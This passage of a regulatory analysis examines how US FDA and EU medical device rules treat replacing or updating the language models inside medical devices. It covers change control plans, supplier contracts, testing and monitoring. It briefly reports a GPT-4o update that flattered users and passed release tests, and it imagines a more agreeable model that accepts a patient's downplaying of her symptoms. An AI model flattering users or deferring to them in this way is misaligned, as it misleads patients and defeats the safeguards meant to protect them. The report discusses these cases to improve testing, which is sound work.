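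Retraining can also improve a model's performance at one hospital and worsen it at another. Wu and colleagues trained models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from three US medical centres and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.645 on images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After retraining on 5,000 Boston images, it scored 0.883 there. Its score on NIH images fell from 0.835 to 0.691, which a maker testing only in Boston would have missed.

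In the last part of the protocol, the maker explains how the update will reach devices already in use, how users will learn about it, and how the maker will monitor safety and performance afterwards. The FDA suggests that the maker consider in advance whether it could return devices to the previous version.

The third part of the plan is the impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks (including unintended bias), and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective. The maker also considers how the changes might affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

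The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It can ask for revisions, and if the problems remain, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA may then authorise the device without it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out a listed change as soon as it has completed the agreed steps and met the pass marks. The maker keeps the evidence in its own quality system.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

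One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real episodes the device detects, stays within a set margin of the original.

The FDA doesn't specify the figures, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The maker must then show that the new sensitivity is above 87%, allowing for chance. If the retrained model detects 89.5% of 1,000 episodes, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 87.6%, and the model passes. With only 200 episodes, the same result would have a lower limit of about 85%, and the model would fail.

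In the FDA's example, the retrained model passes and gives significantly fewer false alarms. The maker updates the labelling, informs users and documents the change, but doesn't need to file a new submission.

In a second scenario, the maker retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms have not changed, but that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan doesn't cover that change or include a method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission.

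### Limits, departures and information for users

A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also says that changes should generally stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for, because the effects of changing these are hard to assess in advance. Baumhardt sees some "wiggle room" because the FDA may accept certain changes to the indications, such as naming an additional compatible device. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of skin lesion software for primary care clinicians wants to release a version for patients. The maker needs a new submission because this version would introduce risks that its plan did not address.

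Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the agreed method. In one FDA example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. If a change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

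A device changed in breach of its plan would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not ship between states. The FDA can try to seize such devices or obtain a court order against the company. A company does not breach its plan by deciding not to make a planned change.

The FDA wants makers to tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the maker should describe the change, the data used and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will learn about updates, for instance through a version history. The public summary of the FDA's decision should outline the planned changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them, though makers can withhold trade secrets.

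Most of this is recommended, but section 515C allows the FDA to require labelling needed for safe use and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The guidance also lists questions for makers to consider, including whether users can decline an update and whether patients will be told if the new version would have given them a meaningfully different result.

### How many devices have a plan?

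Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports this from a research letter by Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues, who call it a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. The vendor IntuitionLabs reports second-hand that 10.2% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025. The share would be lower across all of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, because it authorised some of them before plans became available. IntuitionLabs takes that total from the Congressional Research Service.

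Neither source shows how many plans would allow a new foundation model or how often makers have used their plans. A plan that permits retraining on more X-rays counts the same as one that permits replacing a language model.

### Can a plan cover a model that does not yet exist?

Amir Khan of the FDA confirmed in the webinar that the guidance applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it. He advised makers of generative AI devices to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. None of the examples in the guidance involves replacing a foundation model.

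There is a good argument that a predetermined change control plan could cover a switch to a new foundation model. A maker that intends to retrain its own model is also asking permission to use a model that doesn't exist yet, and the FDA reviews the procedure and the pass marks without seeing the final weights before release. Similarly, in one of the FDA's examples, skin lesion software may run on additional phones and tablets if their cameras meet minimum specifications and the software performs well enough on them.

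A plan for a model swap could follow the same pattern. It might allow a newer pinned version from the same supplier, for the same task and with the same inputs, if the updated device performs at least as well as the original on a fixed set of cases. Those cases could include patients who are confident but misinformed, requests the device should refuse, and safe requests it should answer. If the new model failed, the maker could not use it. The FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader range of changes, and its guidance already allows for changes to a model's architecture.

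Makers also have a practical reason to want such a plan. Without one, they might need a new clearance each time their supplier retires a model, and the product would stop working if the clearance did not arrive before the shutdown date. The pinned version of Claude mentioned earlier lasted about 14 months, less than the 17-month median between authorisations that Wu and colleagues found.

The argument against is that a new foundation model can change many things at once. In ordinary retraining, the maker begins with a model it knows and adds data it has collected. A successor from a supplier may have a different architecture, training data and fine-tuning, and the supplier may disclose little about any of them. The maker could not justify each architectural change, as the FDA recommends, or be sure its test cases were absent from the supplier's training data. It would also have to assess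 the risks of a model it had never used.

The comparison with cameras is weak too. A few measurements can establish whether a camera takes adequate pictures, but no short list can describe how a language model will behave with patients. Fixed tests find only the faults their authors thought of. For example, a GPT-4o update that flattered users passed OpenAI's release tests because none of them measured flattery. The maker of the patient monitor could have kept the old indications and ignored the model's new ability to predict instability, but patients who talk to a language model will encounter its new behaviour whether or not the maker advertises it.

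In the webinar, a participant asked FDA staff whether a plan could allow a maker to move from conventional software to AI. MiRa Jacobs replied that it would depend on the device and the change, but Nicholas Petrick called the approach "a little bit problematic" because the AI might need very different studies from the original software. Replacing one language model with another is a smaller change, but it raises the same difficulty if the new model has faults that the old studies were not designed to find.

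The argument against such a plan is stronger for a device that holds open-ended conversations about symptoms or treatment. The maker cannot list the important ways an unknown model might behave differently, so passing the old tests would be weak evidence of safety. A plan is more plausible if the model has a narrow job and other software limits the consequences of its mistakes. For example, a model might only extract a blood sugar reading from a patient's message, while a fixed protocol checks the number and calculates the dose. The maker could test thousands of messages in advance, including ambiguous ones, and require the patient to confirm the reading. UpDoc is closer to this design than a free-ranging medical chatbot is, though its conversations could still go wrong in ways a test of extracted numbers would miss.

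A maker could instead wait until the successor is available, test it, and apply for clearance of the changed device or an amendment to its plan. The FDA would then have evidence about the actual model. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running during the testing and review. The FDA authorises each plan for a particular version of the device, so a maker that obtains a new clearance for a swap outside its plan must also submit a plan for the changed device if it wants to keep using one.

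## What does the FDA ask when another company supplies the model?

The FDA asks device makers for evidence that the finished device is safe and effective, whether they buy a foundation model or train their own. The agency has no specific requirements for device makers when a supplier alters or replaces a foundation model, so they have to rely on general rules for purchased software. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public how it should handle such changes.

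### How UpDoc separates the conversation from the dose

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, and Innolitics describes it as the first cleared agent to use a language model.

A clinician prescribes UpDoc and sets up the patient's plan in a web portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rules for adjusting the dose, and how to respond to symptoms or to readings that are too low or too high. At home, the patient uses a phone app to report readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, on screen or by talking or typing to the "UpDoc Agent". The app then tells the patient how much insulin to take.

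FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the cloud software into a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. According to the company's own summary, which Innolitics reproduces with the clearance letter, the instructions depend solely on the protocol the clinician has defined. By default, one adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%, though the clinician can set a different limit. If the design works as described, the language model collects the information and fixed rules calculate the dose.

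If a patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, UpDoc stops the calculation, locks, and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A symptom the plan does cover may lead to a different dose or the same lock. The company presents this as a safeguard against raising the dose of someone who has just become unwell.

To obtain clearance, the company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad, and listed the voice and chat interfaces among the main differences. It submitted results from software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing. The FDA lists the product in its database under "Calculator, Drug Dose".

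UpDoc contains a language model, but a reader could not tell this from the public documents. The FDA's decision summary does not mention one, and the company's summary refers only to voice and chat. The FDA may have examined the model closely in the confidential part of the application.

### What UpDoc can change under its plan

The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for UpDoc. The two summaries describe the permitted changes as follows:

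| Type of change | Examples from the FDA | Limit stated by the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, maximum dose that a clinician can set, which symptoms count as low blood sugar | No change to clinical decision logic |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dosing ranges | New formulations and their settings only |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | Stays within the cleared dosing logic |
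| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, portal layout, colours | No change to safety-critical task flows |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, a new glucose monitor, voice commands | No change to the required data or its quality |

None of these five categories mentions replacing the language model. The FDA's summary refers to six categories but lists only five. The company's summary gives five as well, so "six" is almost certainly a mistake. At one point, the FDA's document also cites 2005 software guidance that FDA (2023) had already replaced.

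Before releasing a change, the company must run automated tests of the individual parts, how they work together, and whether existing functions still work. UpDoc must pass every test. Clinical experts also review the change, and the company tests usability where the risk calls for it. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The change must not alter the core clinical decisions. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly.

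These conditions are strict for a calculator but much less so for a conversation, because a language model can record a patient's words wrongly even when the dosing logic hasn't changed.

### What would a new conversational model require?

The company would have a weak case for calling a new language model just another method of data input, even though the plan already allows voice commands. The FDA's examples in this category add a way to enter information that UpDoc already collects, whereas a new model changes how an existing input method interprets what patients say. The FDA also wants plans to list specific changes, and this plan doesn't list a change of model.

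A swap would therefore probably fall outside the plan, but it wouldn't automatically need a new clearance. The company has committed to assessing any such change under its ordinary change control, where the usual test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Suppose UpDoc averages three fasting readings and the clinician has set a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL. The patient reports 128 and 126, then says "one fifteen". The average is 123, so the dose stays the same. If a new model records the last reading as 150, the average becomes about 135 and the rules may raise the dose. The patient could then get more insulin than the clinician intended, even though the dosing code worked correctly.

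The symptom lock could fail in a similar way. A patient says she felt shaky during the night but was probably just tired. Shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar, and the old model records it. A more agreeable model attributes the shakiness to tiredness, as she did, and records no symptoms, so nothing prompts the Clinical Service to lock or to hold back an increase. A test of the dose calculator would not find this change in alignment-relevant behaviour.

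Other parts of the product could prevent both errors. The app might show each reading and ask the patient to confirm it, or require her to complete a symptom checklist that the model can't alter. With such controls and good test results, the company might reasonably document the swap and go ahead. If the lock depends on the model's interpretation of free conversation, a new 510(k) is more likely to be needed, because the swap could weaken a safeguard against serious harm. The public summaries don't make clear which design UpDoc uses.

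Even a perfect test score would not rule out errors in use. Suppose the company draws 300 conversations at random from real use and the new model records all of them correctly. The true error rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would record all 300 correctly about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If patients made 10,000 reports a day, a 1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong entries a day. The company would need about 3,000 conversations recorded without error to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, and the sample would have to include patients who mumble, correct themselves or play down their symptoms.

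The public documents also don't identify the language model or its supplier, so readers can't tell from them whether UpDoc has a pinned version, whether it runs the model on its own servers, or how soon it might have to replace the model.

### Devices whose makers disclose more about the model

Aidoc's recent clearances are more explicit. Innolitics found the phrase "foundation model" in only two public summaries, both for Aidoc products, which the FDA cleared on 7 January and 26 February 2026. The later product checks for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and a fractured or dislocated shoulder.

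Aidoc had disclosed less about an earlier product. It announced its December 2024 clearance for detecting rib fractures as the first based on its CARE1 foundation model, but the FDA summary for that product mentions only a "deep learning algorithm". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies write these applications, believes that makers choose familiar terms to make a new device look more like an older one and to give competitors less information. That is plausible, but Innolitics offers no direct evidence of Aidoc's motives.

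Because Aidoc develops the model itself, it knows when the model changes and can keep the old version as long as it needs to. It can run both versions on the same scans and compare their answers with known findings. A conversation about insulin is harder to test this way because no fixed set of correct answers covers everything a patient might say. Aidoc still has to apply the FDA's ordinary test to each new version.

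Another radiology company, Qure.ai, changed the part of its chest X-ray product, qXR-Detect, that turns each X-ray into features for the rest of the software to use. It replaced a convolutional neural network, an established design for analysing images, with a vision transformer, the type of network behind many foundation models. The FDA cleared the product in January 2026, and the public summary describes the replacement. This is one case, and Innolitics infers the link to foundation models from the architecture, but it shows that a maker can put a change of this kind before the FDA and explain it publicly.

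### Existing duties for purchased software

A device maker must follow the FDA's quality rules even when a change needs no new clearance. In UpDoc's clearance letter, the agency reminds the company that it must review, approve and document every change to the device's design. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that changes under a PCCP must also go through the maker's quality system, and that a new version or model of a device needs a new unique device identifier.

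The quality rules also cover purchasing. Until February 2026, the FDA's own text required makers to evaluate their suppliers, decide how much control each one needed and, where possible, get them to agree to report changes. The agency has since replaced most of that text with the international standard ISO 13485. Under the standard, the purchasing terms include, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will notify the maker before any change that affects whether the supplied product meets the maker's requirements. A maker that learns of a change must assess whether it affects the device.

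This arrangement depends on the maker stating the right requirements. If a contract specifies only a version name, a response time and a level of availability, the supplier could change a safety filter without breaching it. A better contract would also cover filters, default settings and hidden instructions, and give the maker enough notice of changes to repeat its tests. A small device company may struggle to get such terms from a supplier that sells the same service to millions of customers. The FDA can act against the device maker for poor purchasing controls, but its quality rules generally don't apply to companies that only supply components.

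The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, last revised in 2023, covers software that a device maker buys and whose development it doesn't fully control. The maker remains responsible for the device. It should identify the software's exact version, explain what the software does in the device, test it, review its known faults, and keep the wrong version out of the device. For higher-risk uses, the FDA also recommends that the maker show that the developer's methods are adequate, ideally through an audit, and that someone can maintain the software if the developer stops supporting it.

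A pinned version helps the device maker identify the model, but the other recommendations are harder to follow when the model runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier may publish test results and known weaknesses, but no list of faults can be complete for a system with open-ended output. The supplier may also refuse an audit, and when it retires the model, the device maker has no copy to maintain.

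None of these duties closes the gap that Lenz identified, because a supplier's unannounced change doesn't trigger them.

### The FDA's proposed risk grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is its first broad attempt to address these problems. It has 30 pages and 26 questions. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without recommending anything. At the second level, its information directs someone to act. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts without supervision. The other scale measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

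A product can rate low on one scale and high on another. According to Innolitics, the FDA rates advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high risk, though both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without supervision ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision.

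The FDA would judge how directive a product is by what it tells people. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't make it less directive. A long conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the agency would look at realistic exchanges from start to finish. It is considering a higher rating for products that patients use themselves, since patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. It would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few.

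A model swap could therefore move a device up the grid with no change to its stated use. With the older model, a patient asking about a headache might get an explanation of the possible causes and be left to decide what to do, but with the new one she might be told to stop taking a medicine. The maker would have to examine the new conversations to notice the difference.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to its existing risk classes or how much evidence each part would require. Makers can use the grid to think about a device, but not yet to determine whether a particular swap needs review.

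### Testing the finished device and watching for supplier updates

The FDA would have the maker test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A supplier's benchmark results could support an application but not replace the maker's own tests. Prompts, filters, document retrieval and the user interface all affect what the device does with the model's output.

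In the paper, the FDA concedes that the usual approach to software testing may not work. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the paper's warning that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample. The FDA instead looks to how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams on a range of skills and then work under supervision, although nobody can test them on every patient they might meet.

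For devices, this would mean benchmark tests followed by some confirmation in clinical use. The confirmation could range from tests on past patient records to a prospective study, depending on the risk. One option, "shadow deployment", seems well suited to a model swap. The maker runs the new version on live cases and records its output, while patients and clinicians see only the old version's answers. The supplier must keep the old model available until the test ends.

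The first set of benchmark results would serve as a baseline for later versions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA recognises that a device may change because its maker updates or retrains it, its model continues to evolve, or an outside supplier updates the foundation model. The agency is considering responses that range from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, with a PCCP as one option in between. The paper doesn't specify which response a supplier's new model would require, and it asks the public to help decide.

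In Question 24, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that makers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own part of the product. Innolitics had proposed to the FDA in October 2024 that makers repeat a fixed performance test every night, so that an unannounced change by a cloud provider would show up the next morning. Innolitics also advises makers to negotiate pinned versions and notice of changes.

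A nightly test costs much less than a new clinical study and would catch an abrupt decline in performance on the cases it contains. It would catch the problem in the insulin example above only if those cases included patients who play down their symptoms. It also detects a change only after the supplier has made it, possibly after patients have used the changed product for a day.

### More monitoring in exchange for less evidence before sale?

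Beyond supplier updates, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for gradual changes in performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one model version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of these studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. The first argument is especially strong here, since a study of one foundation model may reveal little about the model that replaces it a year later. Innolitics sells the engineering work that such monitoring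 would require, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The trade's weakness is that monitoring finds harm among people already using the device. Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice in one of every 2,000 conversations, and clinicians review 200 conversations a month. They would take ten months on average to see the first case, even if they recognised it immediately. If the device handled 100,000 conversations a month, about 500 patients would have received dangerous advice by then. Automated review could cover many more conversations, but the maker would first have to show that the reviewing model detects the fault. The trade may be reasonable for a device that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct, but it is harder to defend for one that advises patients on insulin without anyone checking.

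### Confidential files on foundation models

MedTech Dive notes that the FDA and the device maker may both find it hard to learn how a supplier's model works. To address this, the agency suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The supplier would send confidential information directly to the agency, and a device maker could refer to the file in its application with the supplier's permission.

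Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), compares this with existing practice for medicines. A gel capsule maker may not want to reveal its ingredients or process to the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know both when it reviews a drug in that capsule.

According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's architecture, training data origin, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, guardrails and whether audit logs are available. It could also include "update notification commitments". These matter most for a model swap, because makers would know when to test again if they were promised notice of changes.

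The file would not authorise the model for use in any device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective. Hall Render sees the file as a way for model suppliers to take part in device regulation without becoming responsible for a particular device.

This could save effort where many products use the same model, because the FDA would have one description of the model and could ask the supplier directly about weaknesses. But confidentiality limits the benefit for makers. A company might refer to a file it has never read, so it could not use the contents to design its tests. If the file showed that a model gives in to patients who insist they are right, the FDA would know to ask about it, but the maker of a medication assistant might learn of the problem only from the agency's questions or from patients.

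The comparison with capsules also has limits. A capsule's composition explains much of how it behaves, and a drug company can test the batches it buys. A language model's architecture and a description of its training data aren't enough to predict how it will answer a frightened patient. The file would also go out of date with each new model unless the supplier updated it.

Suppliers may see little reason to submit a voluntary file. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful. Innolitics suggests that suppliers could use the files to attract medical customers, because the files would make those customers' applications easier. That might persuade a company that specialises in healthcare. A large supplier that makes only a small share of its sales in medical devices may not find the extra business worth the work or the regulator's questions.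 Device makers could encourage filing by choosing suppliers that file, if more than one suitable model is available.

### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that their advice differed widely. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies among the commenters.

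Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies behind these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a persuasive reason not to hold doctors responsible, since a clinician has no access to the model and no time to run hundreds of test conversations. But "developer" could mean the device maker or the model supplier. The supplier knows more about the model, while the maker knows the device's patients, prompts and purpose. The FDA currently holds the maker responsible, even for faults that began with the supplier.

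The US Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers, foundation model providers and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports a grid based on independence and harm but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, two makers could rate similar devices differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for judging them. It also fears that a small difference in rating could bring a much heavier burden, which would encourage makers to design products around the boundaries.

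The Chamber opposes treating products as riskier simply because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sound, but a tool in the first group could move to the second if its new model starts recommending medication changes, and patients would have difficulty noticing the change in what the tool does.

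The Chamber also objects to the idea of general "competency". It would rather have the FDA test whether a device performs specific tasks safely, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would make it easier to compare an old model with a new one, because the maker could repeat each task and see which results had changed. But they could miss behaviour that doesn't belong to any listed task, so the FDA's proposed tests of emotional manipulation and of conversations that drift out of scope are useful.

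Part of the disagreement predates the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed maintained that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new review routes for generative AI. AdvaMed has a point about devices like UpDoc, which the FDA was able to clear as a dose calculator. The radiologists' case is stronger for products in which the model itself gives the medical advice and a supplier can replace that model.

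A formal policy may take years. Covington says the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorising its first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had passed a law on them. If it does the same for supplier updates, other makers will have to learn the rules from public summaries like UpDoc's, which doesn't mention the language model.

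## How does EU medical device law treat a replaced model?

In the EU, a maker that wants to replace the foundation model in a medical device usually has to tell its notified body first, and may have to wait for approval. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no specific rule for changes to AI models, so much depends on the device's risk class, the maker's contract with its notified body and the individual auditor. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would let a maker and its notified body agree in advance on changes that the maker could then carry out alone, but it isn't law yet.

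### Which changes the maker must report

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The class matters because Annex IX, the usual route to certification, has one rule for changes to devices with their own certificate and another for changes to devices that share one.

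Section 4.10 covers devices with their own certificate, chiefly class III devices and many class IIb implants. The maker needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its prescribed conditions of use. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the maker informs the notified body, which decides whether the device needs a new assessment or only a review of the change. If a review is enough and the change passes, the notified body issues a supplement to the certificate.

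This threshold is lower than the US threshold for 510(k) devices because the possible effect need not be significant. Replacing a model that does clinical work would nearly always meet the EU test, even if the new model is better.

Class IIa software and most class IIb software come under Section 2.4. Under this section, the notified body certifies the maker's quality management system for a range of devices, but examines the technical documentation of representative devices only. The maker must report any planned substantial change to the quality system or the range of devices to the notified body, which then decides whether another audit is needed.

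Read narrowly, Section 2.4 might not cover a model swap. The device keeps its name and purpose, so the device range stays the same, and the quality system stays the same if the maker follows its existing procedure for changes. To fill this gap, the MDR requires notified bodies to have procedures and contract terms for changes to a device's approved design, intended use and claims. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the rules for rating a change as "substantial" or "significant" are in the notified bodies' internal procedures and certification agreements. Two makers planning the same swap could therefore get different answers from different notified bodies. Hogan Lovells applies the Section 4.10 test to AI devices generally, and a cautious maker would do the same.

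Oliver Eidel of OpenRegulatory says that, in his experience with earlier machine learning devices, a maker can often release retrained weights without involving the notified body if nothing else has changed and the model does better on a fixed test set. He lists switching to a new model among the riskier changes that this informal practice doesn't cover. He suggests that a maker whose supplier retires a model could switch to a newer one, repeat its tests and release the update, but says the notified body's role would depend on the auditor.

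Comparing two language models raises a further problem. Annex I of the MDR requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and to perform as intended. Hogan Lovells points out that a device that keeps learning could never meet this requirement if "repeatability" meant identical output under identical conditions. Even a language model that doesn't keep learning can fail such a test, because it may word its answer differently each time. A more sensible test would require the clinically important content to stay the same. The maker would then have to define that content before it could tell whether a new model preserved it.

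The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on how to apply the MDR, has published guidance on what counts as a "significant change". The guidance, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to older devices in transition to the MDR. Devices with certificates under the EU's previous directives may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. After a significant change, they need a certificate under the MDR. The guidance does not determine when a device that already has an MDR certificate needs approval for a change.

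### Prof. Valmed: the same documents with a different model

Prof. Valmed is an assistant that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. In April 2025, VDE, a German technology association, announced that Prof. Valmed was the first AI tool for clinical decision support to obtain class IIb certification (*Medical co-pilot*). Ventilators and infusion pumps are in the same class (heise online, *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*). VDE is not neutral, because its health unit advised the maker and a testing centre it founded with the state of Hesse developed the software. The announcement refers to rigorous testing but gives no results.

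Prof. Valmed uses retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, the software usually searches a database for passages relevant to the question and passes them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. Prof. Valmed searches a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers so that the doctor can check them.

Neither VDE nor heise online names the language model, its supplier or the servers it runs on, and neither mentions any later change of model. If the maker chose a commercial supplier's pinned version, the supplier may well have retired it in the twenty months since the announcement, because the Claude version mentioned earlier lasted only fourteen months. If the maker runs open weights on its own servers, the original model could still be in use.

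The database limits a new model's errors but doesn't determine how the model uses the documents. Suppose a doctor asks such an assistant to confirm dabigatran, a blood thinner, at 150 mg twice a day for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and severely reduced kidney function. The database contains the prescribing information, which rules the drug out for such patients. The old model begins its answer with that warning. The new one confirms that 150 mg twice a day is the standard dose, cites the same document, and mentions the kidneys in its last line.

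The new answer would pass a test for invented facts or false citations, because everything in it is true and the reference is real. But a busy doctor might prescribe the drug after reading the first sentence. To detect the difference between the two answers, the maker would have to include questions in which the doctor's plan is mistaken, and have clinicians judge what each answer would lead a reader to do.

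This swap could affect safety. But Prof. Valmed is class IIb software and not an implant, so it would normally come under Section 2.4. Its maker's duty to report the swap would then depend largely on the contract with the notified body.

### Auditors disagree about models on a supplier's servers

A start-up wanted to build a device, probably class IIa, around a language model. Eidel asked a senior person at a notified body whether the start-up could use OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface, expecting a yes. The person replied that notified bodies saw this as a serious problem. The supplier might update the weights, shorten answers when its servers were busy, or suddenly end the business relationship. Eidel concluded that device makers could not realistically use such interfaces for now.

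Several auditors then contacted Eidel, and in March 2026 he added the two opposing views described earlier. Some auditors would accept the interface like any other software library, and they also recommended thorough logging and monitoring. Others consider it unacceptable because the maker lacks full control. A maker's chances of approval may therefore depend on which auditor it gets. All of these accounts are informal and anonymous, and Eidel grouped and summarised them himself without saying how many auditors held each view.

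The senior contact's three concerns are reasonable, and a maker can reduce each one. Pinning the model version removes most of the risk of altered weights. Shortened answers are dangerous if the missing part contains a warning, but the device's own software can check that an answer is complete before showing it. The maker could prepare for a cancelled contract by having a second model ready, preferably one the notified body has already assessed. This would roughly double the testing, but the maker would also have a replacement when the supplier retires the first model.

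The demand for full control of development is harder to justify. A maker that downloads Llama or Qwen had no control over how Meta or Alibaba trained the model. Taken literally, the demand would exclude open-weight models too and allow only models the maker trained from scratch, which few device companies could afford to do.

### Is a weaker model on the maker's own servers safer?

An auditor who rejects supplier interfaces in effect steers makers towards models they can run themselves. Eidel objects that these tend to be less capable than the best commercial models, so patients might be worse off. Whether he is right depends on how much worse the self-run model is and how quickly the maker would notice a harmful change in the supplier's model.

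Suppose a device answers 10,000 questions a week. The self-hosted model never changes and gives 12 dangerous answers a week, or 624 a year. The supplier's model starts at 8 a week, which would be 416 a year, but an unannounced change raises its rate to 30 a week until the maker notices. Each week of delay adds 22 dangerous answers. If the maker notices within nine weeks, the supplier's model is still safer over the year, with at most 614 dangerous answers. After ten weeks the total is 636, and the self-hosted model would have been safer.

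These figures are invented, but they show why neither side can settle the matter in general. For a narrow task, such as extracting a blood sugar reading from a message, an open-weight model may be as good as a commercial one, which would leave little reason to accept the supplier's changes. For difficult diagnostic questions, the commercial model could be better by enough to outweigh several weeks of undetected problems. The six weeks of complaints about Claude Code described earlier suggest that problems could realistically go undetected for that long.

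Self-hosting has another advantage that the calculation leaves out. If a patient is harmed, the maker can put the same question to the same weights years later to investigate. Once a supplier has retired a model, neither the maker nor the notified body can do this. But Eidel argues that a small company's servers may fail more often than a large supplier's, though he offers no data. An outage matters much more for a device that doctors rely on in emergencies than for one that drafts letters.

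### Deadlines for reviewing a change

Notified bodies currently take very different lengths of time over their assessments, often without a clear reason. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets maximum times, which apply from 25 February 2027. They do not apply to procedures for which the maker and the notified body signed an agreement before that date. The limits for changes are the same under Sections 2.4 and 4.10:

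| Stage | Maximum | Starts when the notified body | Ends when the notified body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the planned change | 30 days | receives the complete documentation | approves the change or decides whether it needs further assessment |
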